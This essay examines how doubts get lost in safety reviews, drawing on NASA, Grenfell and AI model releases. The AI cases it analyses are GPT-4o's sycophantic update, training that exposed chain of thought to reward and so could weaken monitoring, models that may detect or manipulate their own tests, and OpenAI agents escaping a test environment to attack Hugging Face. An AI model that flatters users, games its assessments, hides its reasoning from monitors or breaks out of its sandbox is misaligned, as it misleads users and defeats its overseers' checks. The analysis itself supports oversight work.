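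Several reviewers can also divide the report by subject, so that a biologist reads the biology and a security expert reads the security, but then perhaps no outsider reads all of it. Suppose a model could help with dangerous work, and the biologist accepts this risk because safeguards will block such help. The security expert examines only whether someone could steal the model. A thief could remove the safeguards, but neither reviewer has to consider how the stolen model could then help a weapons programme.

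Anthropic also pays for a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. By design, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could confirm that the experts' comments reached the chief executive, but not that he was right to disagree with them. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about auditors of military safety cases.

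### Chains within a release and between releases

Within one release, an AI developer uses two of the arrangements described earlier. Specialists in biology, cyber security and other subjects report to a small group of decision-makers, who must approve the model before it can go ahead. Between releases, the process is more like a handoff. The team assessing Opus 5.5 started from findings about Mythos 5.1, which built on findings about Mythos 5.

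Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change over many releases. Suppose, for example, that each model is 5% more capable than its predecessor. After ten releases, the last is about 63% more capable than the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), yet every card could truthfully report a modest difference. The developer can avoid this by testing each new model against the same threshold, and Anthropic did assess Mythos 5.1 against CB-2 directly. But Anthropic also revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research in April and July. It says the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic may have had good reasons for every revision, but a reader comparing two clearances needs to know whether the threshold was the same for both.

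### How this differs from engineering and medicine

The bracket engineer could look up the strength of steel, but AI developers have few such standards. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could therefore both report "below the threshold" after doing very different amounts of work. Anthropic calls its external review process an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

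Experts also have little time to test a model. Anthropic published the cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only 21 days apart. In 2024, it extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent testing over more thorough work. Developers also keep changing a model while experts are testing it. Waiting for the final version leaves the experts less time, but if they start earlier, they may clear a version that the developer never releases.

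Unlike a steel bracket or a surgical patient's heart, an AI model might also interfere with its own assessment. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also expects that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind the risk assessments, and that people would then have to ask whether the systems had tampered with the evidence. Its August Risk Report already includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude might well find errors that people missed, but if the concern is that Claude can't be trusted, somebody else has to check its review.

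Unlike surgeons, who must either operate or not, AI developers can release a model in stages, with tighter restrictions for some users than for others. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, but the model was so capable in biology that Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards it had first applied to Mythos 5. A biologist who doubted the finding could therefore have influenced the release without persuading the company to cancel it.

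The company can also tighten the restrictions later or withdraw the model, which reduces the harm from a mistaken clearance if someone notices it in time. But it can't take back dangerous advice that a user has already received or recall a stolen copy. Sagan's argument about overcompensation also implies that reviewers who count on fixing problems later may approve a model they would otherwise have held back.

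## Have concerns been lost in the review of AI releases?

In principle, a doubt about an AI model can disappear before it reaches the people who decide on its release. Showing that this has happened requires evidence that someone had an open concern, that a verdict went forward without it, and that later reviewers relied on that verdict. Few public cases are detailed enough to check for all three. In the best-documented case, the people who decided seem to have heard the concern and overruled it.

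### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

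OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days of each other. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), added that some of the company's expert testers had noticed a problem before the launch. Anyone who read only the first would think that OpenAI had made a mistake in training and that its reviewers had missed it.

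| Check before launch | What it found | Could it have caught sycophancy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good | Not reliably, since none of them specifically tracked it |
| Safety tests with the power to block a launch | Nothing that stopped this one | Probably not, because they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
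| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" | Yes, though no tester explicitly named it |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Poorly, because people can enjoy being flattered |

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The architects' standard contract addresses this kind of problem by stating that approving one item does not approve the assembly containing it. OpenAI tested the assembled model, but its tests were not designed to find this flaw.

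### Was the testers' concern lost?

Two groups at OpenAI each had part of the concern. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch decision process. The expert testers were part of that process, but they had only a vague feeling that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". A tester who had been thinking about sycophancy that week might have turned that feeling into a specific objection.

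OpenAI describes the final choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because the users in the trial had responded well. The testers' doubt therefore reached whoever made the decision, so the second part of the test is not met at that level. OpenAI writes "we decided" without naming a person or committee, and it doesn't explain whether the decision-makers heard from the testers directly or read a summary. Some of the doubt may still have been lost before it reached them.

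The researchers' knowledge of sycophancy is a better candidate for a lost concern. They were working on that risk, and OpenAI launched the update without testing for it. But OpenAI doesn't report that any of them doubted this particular update, or that the decision-makers thought the good test results covered sycophancy.

People using ChatGPT that weekend also could not have known that experienced testers had reservations about the update. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. Most users weren't reviewing the model, but a business that had built a service on it might reasonably have taken the launch as OpenAI's judgment that the model behaved properly.

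### Should the testers have won?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's second explanation the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was relying on automated tests and user trials despite the testers' concerns. OpenAI agreed that launching had been "the wrong call". The decision was probably harder than it looks now, because testers may often feel that something is off about a new version that turns out to be fine.

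Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious flaw. The testers say that something feels off about 80% of the flawed updates, but also about 30% of the sound ones. If they say it about a new update, the chance that it is flawed is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%.

More than three-quarters of the updates that testers complain about are therefore sound, and holding back all of them would delay those too. If users like 90% of sound updates but only 20% of flawed ones, and their reactions don't otherwise depend on the testers' feelings, then an update that testers complain about but users like in a trial has about a 6% chance of being flawed. Launching it may be reasonable on those figures.

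But if the flaw is flattery, users might like 90% of the flawed updates too. Their approval would then be no evidence against the flaw, and the chance of a flaw would stay at 23%. Because the trial measured whether users were pleased, it couldn't settle whether the model was too eager to please them. OpenAI's mistake was more in treating the trial as an answer to the testers' doubt than in preferring numbers to feelings.

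OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to do this calculation properly. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

### What OpenAI said it would change

Before this update, OpenAI's tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly tracked general progress and didn't directly block a launch. Afterwards, the company committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was someone's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would publish known limitations even for small updates.

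Under the new rule, a tester's unease can be formal grounds for blocking a launch. But somebody still has to decide how much unease is enough, and the testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off might not have asked to block it. The sycophancy tests are easier to apply, but they cover a flaw OpenAI already knows about. When the next unfamiliar flaw appears, decision-makers could again have only testers' impressions to go on.

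OpenAI made these commitments a week after a public failure. Outsiders would need records of later launches to know whether anyone has used the power to block a launch because of a tester's concerns.

### A clearance that someone checked

Another dispute concerns whether OpenAI's lawyers had approved skipping a review. In May 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

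In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, which was responsible for reviewing new models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Ratnam (2026) reports in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's.

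If Murati's account is right, she did what the pump team could have done, and asked about the clearance at its source.

Even a genuine legal clearance would have covered only whether the company's rules required the safety board to review the model. It would not have been evidence that the model was safe.

On the three-part test, the case is mostly unproven:

- The dispute was about whether a review was necessary, which doesn't establish that anyone had an open concern about the model itself.
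- If the board went on to review the model, no verdict went forward without its review. If it didn't, one may have.
- Murati doubted the clearance enough to check it, so she at least did not simply rely on it.

### How far to trust the testimony

Murati testified under oath, which gives her account more weight than an anonymous quote in a newspaper. She now runs her own AI company, so she has a commercial interest in how OpenAI looks. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), which covers the same testimony, quotes her accusing Altman of telling different people opposite things. But some of her evidence helped him. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board removed him for a few days in 2023, and that she had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully.

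A mismatch between what Altman and Kwon told Murati doesn't prove that either was lying. A lawyer might have given a tentative view that Altman took as final, or they might have been talking about slightly different questions. Murati told the court what she believed, and she was in a better position to judge than an outsider, but she could not observe what Altman had understood.

Altman testified the following week. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers cited Murati and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. This testimony is a reason to be careful with Musk's case, but it does not answer the question about the safety board.

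The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He had sued over OpenAI's turn away from its original charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman, Kwon or Murati was right about the clearance.

Shivon Zilis, a former director of OpenAI, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness. If she is right, this was a different failure from the one in the bracket example, because nobody had told the directors there was a release to sign off.

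### Anthropic's training error

Some assessments go wrong because everyone involved relies on an assumption that nobody has checked. Anthropic disclosed such a case in 2026, involving the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This check is useful only as long as the model has no incentive to make the text look acceptable.

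During training, a *reward function* scores what the model produces, and the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. If the function also takes the chain of thought as input, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. The signs of trouble could then disappear from the reasoning even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

Anthropic had meant to keep chains of thought hidden from the reward function, but in an update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, it reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes the incident. The same technical error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time.

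Any assessment of those three models that assumed the reward function had not affected their reasoning was therefore wrong on that point. Its conclusion might still have been right, but its readers would have put too much trust in the models' reasoning as evidence.

A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful aim, and reading its chain of thought would reveal such an aim 90% of the time. If assessors read it and find nothing, the chance falls to

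(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If training has made the text less revealing, so that reading it would expose a harmful aim only half the time, the chance of such an aim after the same clean reading is about 2.6%. That is five times as high, although the assessors have read the same pages. Nobody knows the real numbers. Exposing 8% of the reasoning may have changed the models very little, particularly if the scores depended mostly on their final answers.

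Comparing one model with the next would not have revealed the error either. Anthropic notes in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview that the model shares some concerning behaviour with Opus 4.6. This comparison helps track a known problem, but the training error affected both models, so it would not show up as a difference between them.

### Who could have raised it?

For most of its life, this error fails the first part of the test, because it was a hazard that nobody had noticed.

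Redwood Research describes an earlier, separate error that also exposed reasoning during the training of Opus 4.6, but in far fewer episodes, concentrated near the end. Anthropic did notice that error, and Redwood argues that the company should then have reworked its development process to prevent a repeat.

After the first discovery, someone could reasonably have asked whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. If an employee did ask, and later assessments went ahead without answering or mentioning the question, then a concern was lost. If instead the team fixed the one fault and assumed the rest was fine, it failed to look further. Redwood's criticism of the process would be fair in either case, but only the company's internal records could show which one happened.

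In the risk assessment, Anthropic also listed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not believe these errors posed significant safety risks for a model at that level of capability, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

This is compatible with much of Redwood's criticism, since an error can do little damage and still reveal a process that would fail when more is at stake. Redwood and Anthropic disagree about how worried to be now. Anthropic based its reassurance on its view of what the current model could do, so a reader who thinks the company underestimates its models has less reason to be reassured.

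The document is also a counter-example to the cold-room story, because Anthropic put the errors among the main points behind its overall judgement of the risk, where a hurried reader would find them. People who relied on the earlier assessments of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had no such warning, but Anthropic could not have warned them before finding the error.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Anyone who runs such a test relies on an assurance that the environment is closed off. The escape proves that this assurance was wrong, but not that a concern was lost. To establish that, one would have to know who gave the assurance and whether anybody had doubted it beforehand.

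KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to internal records of the hack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Reading the records is much closer to an independent check than reading OpenAI's conclusions about them. But this was an investigation after an accident, like the inquiries into Columbia and Grenfell Tower, so it is weak evidence about how outsiders fare when they review a model before release.

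In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the hack. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

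Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property and had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI says it fired the researchers after a thorough investigation. It hasn't said publicly what they allegedly disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether they shared something dangerous, broke a sensible rule by accident or did nothing wrong.

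None of this meets the test for a lost concern, because neither side has linked the firings to a particular doubt about a release. The dispute matters here mainly because it may affect other employees. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues would now be less willing to speak freely. According to KJZZ, OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Even so, employees who aren't sure which conversations with evaluators are allowed may have fewer of them.

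### Why the public record is lopsided

These cases became public for different reasons. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because users could see the problem. Murati's testimony came out because a billionaire sued OpenAI, and the training error became public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A lost concern would probably remain unknown if it caused no problem that users noticed, didn't come up in a lawsuit and would embarrass the developer.

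Flaws in a chatbot's manner are therefore likely to be overrepresented among public cases. Millions of people notice if a model starts praising their bad ideas, but hardly anyone outside the company could notice that a biology test had been too easy. Suppose outsiders learn of only one in twenty lost concerns about dangerous capabilities. After ten such losses, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that they had heard of none. The lack of a public case is thus weak evidence of how well developers handle these concerns.

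The lawyers in the lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose could make witnesses answer questions they would rather avoid, but had little reason to ask what the safety board did next. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the exhibits shared most widely online was a 2023 text message in which Murati told Altman that things were "very bad". The message was about his removal as chief executive and did not mention how OpenAI reviewed its models.

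Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Suppose one company loses five concerns in a year and publishes four of them, while another loses 20 and publishes two. Someone counting public cases would conclude that the second company was twice as careful, although it had lost four times as many concerns. Anthropic's disclosure gave Redwood the material for a critical article. Such outside criticism is useful, but a company that expects it has a reason to disclose less.

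The public record contains even less about cases where review works. If a tester raises a doubt and the team spends a week fixing the model before release, outsiders see nothing unusual. The company may not know that it avoided a problem, because it never finds out what would have happened without the fix. The tester is also unlikely to write an article about it. The public record would look much the same whether such cases were common or rare.

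Accident inquiries have a similar bias towards failures, but they can usually demand documents and question witnesses. For GPT-4o, the public has only what OpenAI chose to write, and the company wrote it after the outcome of the update was known. The testers' original notes might contain a clear objection that later summaries softened, or a passing comment that seemed important only in hindsight.

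## How can a sign-off keep an open concern visible?

OpenAI's testers could say only that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but many concerns that get lost in review are more specific. The cold-room engineer knew that nobody had tested the room in summer, and the directors could have learned this from one line on a form.

### Rewriting a one-line clearance

In an invented example, an AI company is about to release a model. Its security specialist has made this entry on the release form:

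> Cyber: cleared.

She could have written this instead:

> **The model is cleared for release once Priya Nair has settled concern 1. Two concerns are open.**  
> *Question:* Can the model help someone with ordinary programming skills break into a small company's network?  
> *Version:* Snapshot of 2 March, with the misuse filter on.  
> *Evidence:* The model succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts on practice networks. Full logs are in the release folder.  
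> *Not tested:* Attempts longer than two hours, or with web search.  
> *Concern 1:* We don't know how the successful attempt worked. Priya Nair will find out by 12 March.  
> *Concern 2:* The filter may be weaker in Portuguese. Tom Reyes will test it by 30 March. Release can go ahead first.  
> *Void if:* Anyone retrains the model, changes the filter or adds web search.

| Addition | Loss it guards against | How it can still fail |
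| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Readers stretch the verdict beyond its scope, as the pump team did | She may have asked the wrong question |
| Version | The clearance outlives the thing she tested, as when the cold room got a second door | Two snapshots may share a name |
| Evidence | Uncertainty absorption, which leaves readers unable to judge how strong the case is | Nobody opens the logs |
| Not tested | Readers take silence for a pass | She can list only the gaps she has thought of |
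| Owner and date | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it, as with the door seal | The date passes and nobody checks |
| Void if | Anyone who questions an old clearance has to prove that it's wrong | The engineer who adds web search never sees the form |

If a sign-off includes the numbers, readers can work out the rate and its uncertainty themselves. One success in 40 attempts is 2.5%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. An executive who would accept 2.5% but not 13% has a reason to ask for more attempts.

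A summary is most likely to keep the top line of a sign-off, so that line includes the condition on the approval and the number of open concerns. Anyone who shortens it to "cleared" has to delete both, which is harder to mistake for routine editing.

The GPT-4o testers could have used the same form. "The tone feels off and we don't know why" is a valid open concern, as long as someone gets a few days to look into it.

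Nobody has tested this form. In Griffith's experiment with auditors, a plainly worded caveat seemed to help only those who already had doubts, so the form probably also needs a reader whose job is to respond to it.

### Dissent at NASA

NASA tried to create such a job after Challenger. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA opened a headquarters office in July 1986, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, its head lacked direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes and space centres for money. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch. The Board didn't think this was a perfect solution but agreed that such a body should be able to stop a flight.

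The Board recommended a technical authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA reorganised its governance in 2005. NASA (2013) traces both the agency's technical authority and its protection of dissenting opinions to the Board's report.

Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, team members assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or submit a formal dissent. NASA's project management rules require the two sides of a dissent to jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The dissent then goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the Administrator. A flow chart in NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a presentation for staff at one space centre, shows whom to approach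 first. For example, an engineer with a medical concern goes to the centre's chief medical officer.

A formal dissent deals with two of the problems on Columbia. A manager can't summarise the engineer's objection alone, because both of them have to write it. The dissent also goes up the chain of command, so Rodney Rocha could have objected without bypassing that chain.

The dissent process works less well for smaller doubts. NASA warns in the FAQs that a dissent "is a big deal". An engineer who disagrees but supports the decision has not submitted a dissent, so there is none to record. Someone who hasn't finished a test may not disagree with anything yet.

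### Starliner's crewed test flight

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and Starliner could not continue until the crew and controllers recovered some of them. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely return in Starliner. On 24 August, NASA decided to bring it back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

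At the time, this looked like a success for the reforms. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, who said he was "hyper-focused" on combating organisational silence, even if that slowed the agency down. When asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that NASA had not yet made a decision to dissent from. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, later described the talks as tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

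NASA commissioned an independent investigation of the Starliner failure in February 2025 and published the report a year later. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the technical authorities were among those who felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input. More senior bodies had to intervene to get additional data analysed before the final decision. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?", and many people thought the programme's leaders had already made up their minds.

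According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some people felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's last flight. The mission managers' meetings also had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision was made at one of them. One interviewee remembered yelling. That needn't contradict Stich, because Roulette (2026) reports that the worst meetings came early in the mission, and Stich may have meant the later discussions.

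Roulette also quotes an official who saw no "clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA's dissent process was by then well over a decade old. Perhaps it was little help because one side was a contractor. The process also starts from a decision, and these engineers spent weeks in meetings before there was one.

### Anomalies without an explanation

Before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, tests had shown that its thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. Ten thrusters failed on that flight and three on the next, in 2022. In a letter published by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that investigations of the two flights had often stopped at the direct cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". Some of the diagnoses were wrong. NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat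 problem. The investigators say this mischaracterised how severe the problem was.

"Unexplained anomaly" is an honest description, but it is dangerous to use it to close a concern. The anomaly would be an open concern on the rewritten form, with someone responsible for explaining it. A dissent procedure would have reopened it only if somebody had objected to accepting the risk. Outsiders can't tell how much the managers who accepted the risk knew, partly because NASA blacked out many of the technical details.

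A thruster on the crew capsule also failed as the capsule returned without a crew. The Space Review reported in 2024 that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. The investigators later pointed out that if this last backup had also failed, any crew on board would have died. Both accounts are accurate, but only the investigators' account would make a reader worry about the next flight.

NASA was also slow to classify the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, which requires an independent investigation. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports that the classification took 21 months and attributes delays to ambiguous reporting rules. In the meantime, the programme had begun by investigating itself. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A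 Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman added that the category did not put Starliner on a level with Challenger or Columbia.

So the evidence on NASA's reforms is mixed. The objectors got more tests, and the astronauts did not ride home in a spacecraft that engineers didn't understand. But NASA had another capsule available, which made caution much easier than it had seemed to Columbia's managers. We can't tell from one flight how much the dissent process contributed to the outcome.

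### Stopping the work until the answer arrives

Exova's promise of an analysis went into a building control application, and the builders carried on without the analysis. England has since changed the procedure for higher-risk buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Since October 2023, the Building Safety Regulator has had to approve the design of such a building before construction starts (gateway two) and issue a completion certificate before residents move in (gateway three). Builders also need its approval before they make a major change to the design.

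The regulator can approve a design with some documents missing, on condition that they arrive by a point it specifies. That condition puts a deadline on a sentence like Exova's and gives the builder a reason to follow up with the fire engineer.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry went further, recommending that every application at gateway two include a fire safety strategy by a registered fire engineer, who would have to review it at completion. In February 2025, the government accepted 49 of the Inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle.

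The Inquiry also asked the government to keep a public record of what inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees recommend, and what it does in response. An earlier recommendation shows why such a record is needed. In 2013, after a fatal fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, a coroner asked the government to clarify its guidance on how fire spreads over external walls. The government had still not published the revised guidance when Grenfell Tower burned four years later.

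By 2025, decisions at gateway two were commonly taking far longer than the 12 weeks the rules allow for a new building. Developers blamed the regulator, which replied that many applications didn't show how the building would comply. In June 2025 the government announced a fast-track process and more staff. It will take years of fire records to show whether the gateways make buildings safer, but they already stop work that would once have gone ahead with only a promise that the building would comply.

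### Haddon-Cave's shorter safety cases

After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases had grown long partly to justify consultants' invoices and to impress people with their bulk. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared them. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case throughout its life, with one risk register, and the people who flew and maintained it would play a major part in writing the case.

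The new name changes what the author has to show. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". It should also identify where more work is necessary, which gives the author a place to record an open concern.

A shorter document can also leave out more. The directors in the cold-room example wanted one page, and the last caveat was left out of it. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, thought a safety case only needed to point to where readers could find the details. But Kelly warns about safety cases that claim to have dealt acceptably with every hazard and refer readers to a hazard log that shows a less simple position. A sensible compromise would be to put every serious unresolved hazard in the short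 document and leave the resolved ones in the log. In the Nimrod case, one sentence saying that 40% of the hazards were still open might have been more useful than the rest of the file.

Haddon-Cave based these proposals on his inquiry and on expert opinion, not on a trial. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, although the Authority's regulations still use the term "safety case".

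### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sees a more basic problem than length. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Leveson wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead. She also points out that most papers about safety cases offer opinions or advice on writing them, but no data on whether they work.

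Haddon-Cave agrees with much of the criticism and calls some safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, but he still considers them invaluable when people use them properly. Another defense is that other kinds of approval have the same bias. The 737 MAX was certified, and a regulator who wants to believe a manufacturer can do so without a safety case. A safety case at least puts the argument in writing, so critics can challenge it.

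*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) explains Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for recording doubts in the assurance case itself. The people writing the case record each reason for doubting its argument as a *defeater*. They investigate it, then either change the case or write down why the doubt fails. The defeater stays on record either way, so a later reviewer can see which doubts they have already considered. If they can't resolve a defeater, it becomes a *residual doubt*, which someone has to assess and knowingly accept.

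In the invented AI clearance, one defeater might be that the model recognised the practice networks as a test and held back. The specialist could rebuild a few of them to look like real companies and try again. If the model did no better, she would add that result as her answer to the defeater. The lack of attempts longer than two hours might be a residual doubt, because there's no time to run them before release. An executive would then have to accept that doubt by name. Residual doubts also add up, like the chances of error behind the cold room's nine green cells. With 20 independent doubts, each 1% likely to be serious, the chance that at least one is serious is about 18%.

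Leveson could answer that the same biased authors will choose defeaters they can rebut. That seems right, and it's a good reason to have outsiders write some of the defeaters.

Psychologists have some evidence that considering the opposite view reduces bias. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposing results. Students told to be fair still favoured the study that agreed with them. This bias did not appear in students told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been reversed. But the students had no stake in the answer, unlike an engineer whose product is due to launch, and there seems to be no comparable test of defeaters in real safety cases.

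### Safety cases for AI

For AI, the approach is still mostly a proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as part of development. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate "nascent". Habli and Kelly had earlier warned that diagrams of a safety argument can create an "illusion of truth".

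Training may need its own clearance. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The condition "void if anyone retrains the model" is useless for a clearance to train, because training constantly changes the model. The specialist would have to tie the clearance to a test result, for example by making it void if the model succeeds in more than 4 of 40 attempts, and someone would have to keep repeating the test.

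### What caveats cost

Each of these remedies adds something to read, and hospitals' experience with drug alerts shows the risk of adding too much. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, but many of the warnings don't matter for the patient in question. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, so doctors learn to dismiss alerts without reading them.

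Defensive caveats have the same effect. Suppose that one clearance in ten hides a serious problem, and that the specialist adds a warning to all of those and to 5% of the others. A warning then means that the chance of a serious problem is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

If fear of blame leads her to add a caveat to 80% of the others, the chance that a caveat marks a real problem falls to about 12%, barely above the 10% that readers would have assumed anyway. Readers then learn almost nothing from her caveats, even though she has disclosed every real problem. Some of Griffith's auditors already see specialists' caveats as nearly uninformative.

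Requiring an owner and a date for each concern discourages empty hedging, because a specialist who writes "there may be unknown risks" has to say who will look for them and by when. It also discourages real concerns. If the person who raises a concern usually has to own it, busy people will learn to keep quiet, so someone else should assign the work.

Caveats also cause delay, so the rewritten clearance separates concerns that block the release from those that don't. But a project can slip by years without allowing time for a long investigation. In the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. An engineer who needed a year to explain a thruster failure would nearly always have seemed to be holding up an imminent launch. A single postponement, openly set long enough for the investigation, might have caused less delay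 overall.

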